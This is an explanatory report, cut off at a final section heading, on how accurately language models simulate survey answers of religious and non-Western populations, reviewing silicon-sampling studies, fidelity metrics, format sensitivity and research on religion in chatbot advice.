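# How faithfully language models simulate the beliefs of religious and non-Western populations

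## Synthetic survey respondents and how their accuracy is measured

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a particular person or member of a particular group would. The model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The prompt includes a persona, which is a description of the person or group to simulate, with details such as country, age, education and religion. Researchers call a set of these answers a silicon sample, and they call a synthetic respondent built from one person's detailed records a digital twin.

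Synthetic survey respondents are attractive mostly because of their low cost. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes an industry that offers survey answers within minutes, for a fraction of the price of fieldwork, and for populations that are hard or expensive to reach. Esomar, the market research industry's association, has issued guidance for buyers.

Many religious and non-Western populations appear in fewer surveys, which makes synthetic respondents a more attractive substitute but leaves less data to check them against. The questions are also difficult, such as whether God exists, whether there is a hell, or whether divorce is ever justifiable. A model can get a country's average right on such a question and still be wrong about most of the people in it, so a claim that simulated answers are "accurate" means little unless the reader knows which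 comparison was made.

### From a person to a prompt and back

Suchecki and Florès drew 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey, a large academic survey of social attitudes, and built one synthetic respondent from each of the 14,000. One persona describes a 47-year-old Polish woman who lives in a town or small city, has 14 years of education and a paid job, shares a household of three, copes on her present income and calls her health good. The profile names no religion, but it includes her answers to 21 questions about values. She rates equal treatment of people as "very much like me", seeking adventure as "a little like me", and following traditions and customs as "somewhat like me".

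The prompt lists all 31 attributes, tells the model to role-play "as a consumer with these attributes", and then asks a single question. The model must pick one of the listed options and return nothing else. Each question goes to the model in a fresh conversation, so it cannot see its earlier answers. One of the fifteen questions Suchecki and Florès used asks how religious the person is, on a scale from 0 to 10. To answer it for this woman, the model has her country (Poland), her age and circumstances, and her moderate attachment to tradition.

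If the model returns 7 and the woman answered 4 in the survey, the model is off by three points. Its guess may still be a good one if most Polish women with a profile like hers would answer 7.

Suchecki and Florès tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, both light models rather than the strongest of 2026. Over all fifteen questions, the simulated answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the people behind the personas (1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, 0 no relation). Suchecki and Florès also used the human data to estimate the typical answer for each profile, such as a Polish woman of 47. The simulated answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with this typical answer, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers, so the models followed it more closely than real people did.

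### Where the method came from

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) popularized the idea. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many biases, each resembling those of some human group, rather than the single fixed slant that critics usually described in such models. They also argued that giving the model a suitable backstory could elicit the right bias. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in a range of human groups.

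"Out of One, Many: Using Language Models to Simulate Human Samples" sets four criteria for algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which a model reproduces the patterns of attitudes found in human groups. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text. They should be able to work out the persona from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content. The patterns linking ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in comparable human data. The paper sets no numerical thresholds for these criteria and instead calls for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups.

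Argyle and colleagues' sampling method addresses the objection that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any population. If V is a vote and B is a backstory, the share of people who vote a certain way is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backstories. A model's training text gives it a skewed P(B), so they took the backstories from a nationally representative survey and used the model only for P(V | B). The correction works as long as the model's P(V | B) is about right. If the model misrepresents the views of devout people in some region, reweighting the backstories cannot fix the error.

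Three studies followed, all on American politics. In one, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged these lists alongside human ones. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

The vote study used the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, for 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each backstory gave a person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and a few other facts, and GPT-3 completed a sentence about whom that person had voted for. The simulated Republican share was 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the survey. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020, which came after the model's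 training text ended. Individuals' simulated and reported votes had correlations of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three elections, using a version of correlation made for yes-or-no answers.

Those correlations depend heavily on the party label in the backstory. Among strong partisans, the simulated and real votes agreed 97% of the time. Among pure independents, whose label doesn't help predict their vote, agreement was between 53% and 62% on a two-way choice, and the correlation in 2020 was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. But assuming that every partisan votes for their party's candidate would presumably have worked about as well for the strong partisans, without a language model.

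In the last study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and asked for the twelfth. They then compared how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated in the human and the simulated data, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The mean difference was −0.026, and pairs that were weakly associated in the human data were mostly weakly associated in the simulated data too.

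This understandably encouraged others. The word-list study cost $29 to run on GPT-3, and Argyle and colleagues suggested that researchers could use such models to try out question wordings and pick promising hypotheses before paying human participants. They wrote that the models could serve "prior to or in the absence of human data", presented the method as general, and invited other fields to test it.

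Follow-up studies had less uniform results. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and replaced the individual backstories with traits drawn separately at random from the group's totals. In ten runs, Joe Biden's simulated share of the 2020 vote was between 56.6% and 58.0%, compared with 58.9% in the ANES. Drawing traits separately loses the real combinations in which they occur, so this close match mostly shows that a vote total is a weak test. The match was far worse on ten other topics. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was about 0.0004 for the vote but averaged 0.25 for white respondents and 0.63 for Black respondents across the other topics. On gay marriage, it was 0.36 for people who attend church and 0.17 for those who do not.

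Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, had ChatGPT take on ANES respondents' profiles and rate feelings towards social and political groups. When they ran a typical political science regression on the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients were wrong and 32% flipped sign, according to *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of the early studies. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT 5.4, on a less-studied national population and found that its answers still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

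Nearly all of the early evidence on synthetic respondents concerns Americans. Psychologists call the populations that dominate their experiments WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Training text is most plentiful for these populations, so a method that works for them may not work as well for others. Testing this requires surveys of those other populations.

### The surveys that serve as benchmarks

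The World Values Survey (WVS) is the broadest of these. It began in 1981 and has run representative national surveys in almost 100 countries, using much the same questionnaire everywhere. It asks about religion, family, politics, work and trust. Most recent comparisons with language models use Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the results of the World Values Survey into a cultural map, a scatter plot with one point per country. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, deference to authority and family ties, to secular-rational values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour tolerance, participation and individual autonomy. The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries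 on ten indicators. According to the survey, countries' relative positions have stayed stable since the early 1980s, while populations that grow richer and better educated move towards the secular, self-expressive upper right of the map.

The map is useful for testing a model because researchers can give the model the survey questions and plot its answers alongside those of real countries. But each point is a national average, and the 70% refers to variation between countries, not between people. A simulated Egypt could match the real Egypt's position exactly even if every simulated Egyptian gave the same answers.

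For questions about God and the afterlife, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has more detail. Its Religious Landscape Study covers the United States only, with rounds in 2007, 2014 and 2023–24, and Pew surveys religion in other countries as well. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Religious and spiritual beliefs*, report from the latest round that 83% of US adults believe in God or a universal spirit, 86% in a soul, 67% in heaven and 55% in hell. Belief in God stands at 97% among Christians, 93% among Muslims, 85% among Hindus, 74% among Buddhists and 72% among Jews. For heaven, which the questionnaire describes as a place "where people who have led good lives are eternally rewarded", the Hindu figure drops to 48% and the Jewish one to 39%. (Whether such questions mean the same thing in every tradition is a difficulty of its own.)

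Human benchmarks have errors too. When Pew moved the study from the telephone to the web and paper, more people said they did not believe in God, and Smith and colleagues warn against comparing the share of non-believers with earlier rounds. Some of the gap between a model's answers and a survey's results may come from how the survey was done. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew surveys real people and does not use simulated opinion in its own polls.

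### Four kinds of match

Individual fidelity is how often the simulated answer matches the real person's. Aggregate fidelity is how closely the simulated distribution of answers matches the population's. A simulation can also be right or wrong about differences between groups, such as the gap between Hindus and Muslims in belief in hell, and about correlations between a person's answers, such as whether those who believe in God also believe in a soul.

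A simulation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, shuffling the answers to each question separately among all respondents in a real survey preserves every overall distribution, but individual answers then match only by chance, and the differences between groups and correlations between answers disappear. Shuffling only within each country preserves the differences between countries. If each person's answers are also kept together, the correlations remain too, although individual answers still match only by chance. Adding one step to everyone's answer where the scale has room distorts the distribution but leaves the differences and correlations intact.

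Actual simulations also show that accuracy on totals does not guarantee accuracy on subgroups or individuals. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes an earlier test in which simulated totals on familiar political questions came within four percentage points of the human ones, although many of the subgroup figures were wrong. Morris and Leff work for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's own test, in which simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Individual answers have proved even harder to simulate. C. Wang's study of the European Social Survey, cited by Suchecki and Florès, recovered almost nothing at the individual level under any condition, and its accuracy at that level was not associated with its accuracy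 on aggregates. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that digital twins capture some relative differences among people but not each person's specific judgments.

Correlations between answers get the least attention, but they matter for religion because people's beliefs are often inconsistent. In Pew's data, 7% of American atheists believe in God or a universal spirit, and a third believe that humans have a soul. A simulated atheist who rejects everything supernatural would be more consistent than many real ones. Suchecki and Florès found that models' answers to their fifteen questions were also more consistent than humans' answers. They estimated that it takes nearly ten independent patterns to describe the humans' answers and about five to describe each model's.

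### Measuring distance and spread

A survey question might have four ordered answers, from 1 ("not at all important") to 4 ("very important"). Suppose 10% of the humans choose 1, 20% choose 2, 30% choose 3 and 40% choose 4, while the model always answers 3. Both means are 3.0, so the model would score perfectly on a comparison of means.

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of scale steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here, moving every answer to 3 takes two steps for the 10% at 1, one step for the 20% at 2 and one step for the 40% at 4, so the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 steps. Adding up the gaps between the cumulative shares gives the same figure: |0.1 − 0| + |0.3 − 0| + |0.6 − 1| = 0.8. Because the measure takes the order of the answers into account, confusing "very important" with "rather important" counts as a smaller error than confusing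 it with "not at all important". It does not suit unordered answers, such as the name of a religion. A step is also a larger part of a four-point scale than of a ten-point one, so some researchers divide by the length of the scale before comparing questions.

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the two spreads match perfectly. The standard deviation is 1.0 for the human answers and 0 for the model's, so the ratio is 0.

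Simulated answers can have a spread ratio near 1 and still vary unrealistically. Suchecki and Florès report variances, which are the squares of standard deviations. Gemini's answers had on average 87% of the human variance, equivalent to a spread ratio of roughly 0.93, but most of that variance came from differences between personas. The variance that the persona could not predict was about a quarter of the total human variance for Gemini and about four fifths for the humans, so people with the same profile differed from one another much more than their simulated versions did.

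### Why a score needs a simple rival

In the example above, a rule that always gives the most common human answer, 4, matches 40% of the people. The model that always answers 3 matches 30%. Drawing answers at random from the human distribution also matches 30% on average, even though the resulting distribution is perfect.

| Way of answering | Mean | Wasserstein distance | Spread ratio | People matched |
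|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 30% |
| Always 4 (the commonest answer) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 40% |
| Random draw from the human answers | 3.0 | 0 | 1 | 30% |

The rule that does best on individuals does worst on distance. Anyone free to choose the measure afterwards could defend any of the three.

What counts as a good score also depends on how much people agree. Answering "yes" for every American matches 83% of them on belief in God and 55% on belief in hell. This rule uses no information about individuals, yet it is more accurate than a model that scores 80% on God, though less accurate than one that scores 65% on hell. In a country where nearly everyone believes, always giving the most common answer scores close to 100%. A fair test therefore compares the model with a simple predictor that uses the same sort of information, such as the most common answer in the person's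 country or in their religious group within it. When the model predicts a whole distribution of answers, the natural comparison is the distribution from the country's previous survey or from a neighbouring country.

Suchecki and Florès describe work by Kumagae and Kaneko, who measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers lay from the nearest simulated set on two US social surveys. Under their main settings, all six models they tested did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently from the human totals and so did not account for how one belief relates to another.

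People do not always give the same answer twice, which also limits how accurately a simulation can be expected to predict their answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Park and others, who built simulations of about 1,000 Americans from long interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Because people's own answers were not fully consistent, the simulations matched fewer than 85% of the original answers.

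Measured accuracy also depends on choices made by the researchers who run the simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of these choices: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, how much demographic detail the persona contains, and how the answer scale is presented and sampled. Hullman and colleagues warn more generally about validating a model in one setting and then trusting it in another. In the largest comparison they review, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among humans. Checking the models only against known positive findings would not have revealed these false positives, and even that check is impossible for a population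 that nobody has surveyed.

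## What models answer when no persona is assigned

A language model will answer a survey question even if the prompt doesn't tell it whom to simulate. Since 2023, researchers have compared these default answers with survey data to find which real population's answers they most resemble. The results also matter for synthetic respondents, because a persona has to change the model's answers most for the populations that the default answers fit worst.

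### The first comparisons

Later studies followed the method of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023). The paper compared models with 60 American demographic groups on about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option's letter as the next token. They treated these probabilities as the model's distribution of answers and measured its Wasserstein distance from each group's distribution.

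Base models' answers came closest to those of Americans who were politically moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Training on human preferences shifted the answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy groups. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) dispute what both results mean. A model's political leaning was also a poor predictor of its answers on religion. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that two generally liberal OpenAI models in the study gave notably conservative answers on religious topics.

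Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to some 60 national populations, using about 2,300 questions from the WVS and Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys. They tested Anthropic's Claude and found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues found that the people models resemble are mostly WEIRD.

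In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart–Welzel map. All five were closest to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and furthest from the group labelled African-Islamic. They all leaned towards self-expression values to a similar degree, but Khan and colleagues note that they varied considerably on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, which includes religion.

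Positions on the map also depend on which countries are included. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilt the map using only countries with complete data on all ten of its questions, which left 88 countries instead of 107. Most of the loss came from gaps in the data for several European countries.

### Naming a country in the prompt

Tao and colleagues also tried naming a country in the prompt as a remedy, and measured whether the model's point moved towards that country's real position. According to Khan and colleagues, this helped for some countries but failed for others, and sometimes made the match worse.

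*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on models with freely downloadable weights and again found a partial correction. Results improved greatly for many African-Islamic, South Asian, Latin American and Orthodox European countries, because those results had the most room to improve. Software that automatically searches for better prompts raised the average further, but results for some countries remained poor, which the average alone would have hidden.

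Khan and colleagues found much worse results on individual questions. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 180 questions as people from each of 15 countries would. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. After they optimised the prompt with examples of real answers, the ratio was still 1.94. So, on average, real answers from a different country were a better guide to a country's views than a model prompted to represent it. Some of the gap may come from the measure, because a model that picks a single option will often choose one at an end of the scale, where national averages rarely fall.

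### Which countries come closest

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with 66 countries and territories in Wave 7 of the WVS, using 144 opinion questions. They asked each model to write out a percentage for every option, a method that had worked better in earlier tests, and did not read probabilities off the answer letters.

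The score for a single question is 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options. A distance of 0.8 steps on a four-point question gives 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73. These scores are averaged over all questions. GPT-5 had the highest average across countries, at 0.862.

DeepSeek-R1, the model whose country results the paper discusses in most detail, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). On a four-point question, the American score corresponds to an average distance of 0.31 steps and the Egyptian score to 0.64, about twice as far.

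The ranking doesn't divide neatly into West and non-West. Slovakia and Mongolia came after Chile and ahead of Canada. China was among the six furthest, along with Jordan, Bangladesh and Libya, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose model handles Chinese well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the large amount of English and Spanish text online explains the top of the list, but this can hardly explain Mongolia's high position.

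They also averaged the answers of all the countries and scored this average against each country, just as they had scored the model. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were even closer to the world average than to DeepSeek-R1, so a better explanation for their high scores is probably that their opinions are fairly typical. The model matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better. For most countries, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, the world average was a better guide to opinion than DeepSeek-R1's default answers.

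Liu and colleagues also tested whether the language of the prompt matters, in ten countries where the WVS had used a single language. The table gives scores for two of these countries, averaged over the eight models.

| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 |
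| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Translating the prompt helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. Across all the models, countries and types of prompt, translation improved the match in over 82% of 240 cases. This contradicts an earlier result from Durmus and colleagues, who tested one older model and read its answers from letter probabilities. Even with translation, China scored well below what DeepSeek-R1 achieved for the United States in English. The eight languages were Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese. They did not include Arabic, Bengali or Burmese, so the test left out most of the countries that the models matched worst.

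### Differences within Europe

Country averages don't show which people within a country resemble the model. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a Ghent University study, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered each question 20 times in English, and the study used its most frequent answer.

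Here the score for one person and one question is 1 − d/R, where d is the number of steps between the person's answer and the model's, and R is the number of options. If a person answers 4 on a five-point question and the model answers 2, the score is 0.6. Disagreement among people lowers this score, so it can't be used to judge whether a model did better or worse than those tested by Liu and colleagues.

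The ten models' overall scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745. A model can score well without understanding Europeans by choosing answers near the middle of the scale, which are never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest, tended to do this. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the overall scores.

Sweden was closest to the models and Bulgaria was furthest, with scores 0.0896 apart, a little under half a step on a five-point question. Scandinavian and central European countries scored high, and some Balkan and Baltic ones scored low. Among social groups, Muslims were furthest from the models, scoring 0.035 below the general average and 0.051 below Protestants. Eastern Orthodox respondents also scored low. Religious people generally scored lower than non-religious people, and richer and better educated people scored higher than others.

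Wightman and colleagues tested whether differences in population makeup fully explained the differences in country scores. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of ages, incomes, education, religions and other characteristics. The spread between countries barely narrowed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of country scores fell from 0.032 to 0.029. The reweighting balanced religion less well than other characteristics, so religion could still explain some of the remaining spread.

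A person's country and 15 social characteristics explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. More than half of the variation was therefore between people from the same country with similar social characteristics. A statement such as "the model is far from Muslims" describes an average and is a poor guide to how far the model is from a particular Muslim.

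Several of the questions were about gay rights and gender equality, and on these most models either supported equal rights or declined to answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the low scores of religious people may reflect conservative views on such topics. None of the questions were about God or the afterlife. Surveys of religion in Asian countries test religious belief more directly.

### How far the answers depend on the format

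The order of answer options somewhat affects how people respond to surveys, but for language models the effect can be large enough to decide the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey. They rearranged the answer options but kept the letters in place, so that "female" was sometimes A and sometimes B.

A model that responds only to what the options say would choose each letter equally often across all orderings of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore measured "A-bias" as the probability of choosing A minus 1/k, where k is the number of options. A model that always chooses A on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. Every model had a substantial bias, and the smaller models had the strongest. GPT-2 would have seemed to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population depending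 on which option came first in the question about sex.

Averaging over all arrangements removes this bias. After averaging, base models' answers were close to an even split among the options, whatever the question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. This was true on 19 of the 25 questions even for GPT-4, the model most similar to the census.

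A model that answers at random can appear to agree with a divided population. Suppose it assigns 25% to each of four answers about the importance of religion. In one country, people's answers split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. In another, 70% choose "very important", and the other options get 20%, 7% and 3%. The Wasserstein distance from the model is 0.15 steps for the first country and 1.07 for the second, so the model would seem to share the first country's views on religion.

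Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in both the census data and the American and international opinion surveys that Santurkar, Durmus and their colleagues had used. The low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups that base models had seemed to represent best had the most evenly spread answers within their categories. A devout country where almost everyone gives the same answer will therefore appear far from such a model, regardless of what the model has learned about that country.

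Most of these models were small or old by the standards of 2026, but the answers of larger and more recent ones also change with the format of the question. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the options on their 180 questions, and separately varied whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its full text. These changes don't alter what a question means, but they often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

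The answer options also affect what models say. Earlier researchers made GPT-4o choose between lives in two countries and reported that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues gave it a four-point scale without a neutral answer and likewise found a hierarchy. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries. The hierarchy may still be informative, but only about how the model answers when it cannot decline to rank people.

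Indirect tests have the same problem. In the same study, models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking models for reasons before the rating greatly changed their preferences between long-term and short-term orientation but had almost no effect on their preferences about hierarchy.

### How much of the country pattern survives

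Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and recalculated every country's score. Across the eight models, the correlation between the old and new scores ranged from 0.966 for Aya-23 to 0.997 for GPT-5. Countries that were close to a model therefore stayed close, even if the model's answers changed.

This rules out option order as the main cause of the ranking, but it doesn't rule out guessing. A model that split its answers evenly would also produce a stable ranking, with the most divided countries at the top. Guessing is an unlikely explanation for recent models, though. Liu and colleagues checked whether models answered four questions about belief in God consistently, and did the same for gender equality and democracy. Only GPT-3.5 contradicted itself, on belief in God and on democracy. Models that were guessing would presumably have contradicted themselves more often.

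Wightman and colleagues also calculated the scores of a hypothetical model that always picks the midpoint. Some groups were closer to this model than others, because people differ in how often they choose extreme answers. But these differences did not account for the main pattern in the real models' scores. When the researchers resampled each model's 20 answers to each question, the overall scores changed noticeably, but the gaps between groups stayed stable. The researchers did not test other wordings or option orders.

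Models' default answers thus seem to be closer to those of Americans and Protestant northern Europeans than to those of Egyptians, or of Muslims in Europe. This broad pattern appears across different surveys, models and ways of collecting answers. Precise scores for a model or country, and a country's exact rank, are much less reliable.

### Religion in everyday advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely give it a numbered list of options. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) looked at free-text answers to ordinary questions about topics such as grief, marriage and honesty. The questions, which did not mention religion, included "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "What happens after we die?"

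Twenty-seven models each answered 150 such questions once, with no other instructions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then gave full marks to any answer that referred to religious ideas, practices or leaders, even in passing. The average score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Most models scored close to this average, but xAI's Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often.

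For comparison, Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 US adults, who each rated ten questions on whether they would expect the answer to mention religion. The average rating was around 3 ("maybe") on a scale from 1 to 5. People who were more religious expected more references, but non-religious people also gave moderate ratings. The survey described the questions as ones that might come up "between two ordinary people" and didn't mention AI. Someone who expects a friend to bring up prayer may not want a chatbot to do so.

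The figure of one in twelve looks more dramatic than it is because of how the questions were chosen. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between human expectations and model answers. Most of the original 343 came from real conversations with ChatGPT, from which language models had selected questions whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Twenty-six of the final 150 came from Latter-day Saint materials. Because the questions were chosen to reveal omissions, the score doesn't measure how often models leave out religion in everyday use.

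Across the full pool of 343 questions, which gives a fairer picture, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' mentions of religion was 0.257. Models were slightly more likely to mention religion where people expected it, but expectations were a poor predictor.

Wingate and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which questions models tend to answer without mentioning religion. In their summary, they write that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death or meaning than for practical problems such as grief and marriage. But in one passage of their results, they report higher scores for questions about grief than for questions about meaning and purpose. Until they resolve this contradiction, there is only weak evidence that models treat religion as philosophy rather than as practical help.

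The judging also seems to have missed some mentions of religion. The study gives GPT-5.4's response to someone who had made many mistakes in the past year as an example of an answer without religion. But the response suggests, in serious cases, talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", and a spiritual advisor seems to count as a religious leader under the study's generous rule.

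Despite these problems, the low scores across so many companies' models are hard to dismiss. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how the companies' models should behave. They infer that the models leave religion out because their training favours secular and therapeutic advice, not because anyone decided they should.

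### Advice on changing religion

Models discuss religion when users raise it, but they treat religions unequally. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religious category all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tested every pair of 14 categories, including atheist and agnostic, in both directions, which made 182 requests per model and 3,640 answers in all.

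GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1, strongly discouraging the change, to 7, strongly encouraging it. Six people rated a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4's rating was within one point of theirs in 88% of the comparisons. For each category, Israelsen and colleagues subtracted the average rating for leaving from the average rating for joining. A positive result means that the models were more encouraging to people who were joining than to people who were leaving.

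On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism in this sense. They favoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics least. The odds that a model would encourage joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage leaving were 58% higher. For atheists, the odds that a model would encourage leaving were 103% higher than for Catholics.

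Models that rarely bring up religion in everyday advice were, on average, more supportive of leaving atheism than of joining it, which complicates the idea that models are secular by default. One reason may be that most models tended to encourage whatever change the user proposed, and an atheist drawn to a religion describes a search for something. But users drawn to atheism got less of this encouragement. Unlike most models, Anthropic's tended to discourage changes of any kind.

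Models also disagreed in ways that the averages don't show. Buddhism came out almost even overall only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and others strongly disfavoured it. Differences between religions accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings, and differences in how models treated the same religion accounted for another 21%. The advice a person gets therefore depends partly on which company's product they use.

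Treating religions differently isn't always unfair, since some don't seek or accept new members and some demand much more of members than others do. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving, as a careful human adviser might. Israelsen and colleagues therefore avoid calling the differences bias and suggest that the more basic problem may be inconsistency. The overall pattern held when they rephrased the request, for example by having the user say that they had already decided. However, their instructions to the judging model described its task as detecting bias, which may have affected the ratings.

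Both studies of advice come from the Consortium for the Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI, which includes researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. The results would be more convincing if a group with no religious ties replicated them, particularly for questions that depend on judging when religion is relevant.

### Whether silence about religion is neutral

Wingate and colleagues argue that a model that leaves religion out is taking a position. They draw on the media researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross, who argued in 1976 that representation in the media signals a group's social existence and that absence amounts to erasure. On this view, secular advice is one tradition among several. An answer about guilt that offers lists, new habits and therapy recommends one way of dealing with guilt, but many people would think first of confession, repentance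 and absolution. In informal trials, Wingate and colleagues found that models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach but seldom to a priest or imam.

One argument for leaving religion out of an answer is that a question about a failing marriage doesn't show whether the user is a Baptist, a Hindu or an atheist who left a strict church. Unrequested religious advice can also feel like proselytising, a worry Wingate and colleagues accept as reasonable. The model would have to choose which religions to mention, and the results on conversion give little reason to expect an even-handed choice. Every answer also omits nearly everything that might be relevant, so defenders of silence can ask why religion in particular should be included. Wingate and colleagues cite people's expectations, but they measured these only among Americans.

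Whether an answer that leaves out religion is neutral depends largely on what it offers instead. Wingate and colleagues criticise GPT-5.4 for telling a user that the universe is 13.8 billion years old without mentioning creation narratives. This is a weak example, because the user asked for a fact and got it. The criticism is stronger for advice on guilt or grief, where an answer that recommends a therapist and a support group but no clergy selects some sources of help over others and is hard to call neutral.

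To measure whether models do this systematically, researchers would need to count how often answers mention therapists, philosophers and support groups and how often they mention clergy and prayer, then compare the two for users in different countries. Wingate and colleagues counted only the religious references. They propose that models present religious help as one option among several, or ask whether the user would like a religious perspective. If the model asks, it doesn't have to guess the user's religion.

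## Simulating people in different countries from a profile

When a model's default answers match a population's views poorly, the obvious remedy is to tell it who to answer as. The simplest personas give a country and a few demographic facts, such as age, sex and education.

Early tests suggested that such personas work best for populations that are already easy to survey. In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) had GPT-3.5 choose between environmental protection and economic growth on behalf of WVS respondents in the United States, Sweden, Japan, Singapore, Brazil and South Africa. The simulated answers best matched the real ones in Western, English-speaking and developed countries. Luo and colleagues (2024) tried the same model on American, German and Chinese surveys and also got better results for English speakers. The model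 simulated votes more accurately than opinions. Neither study covered enough countries to show whether language, wealth or culture caused the differences in accuracy between populations.

### Models against a lookup table

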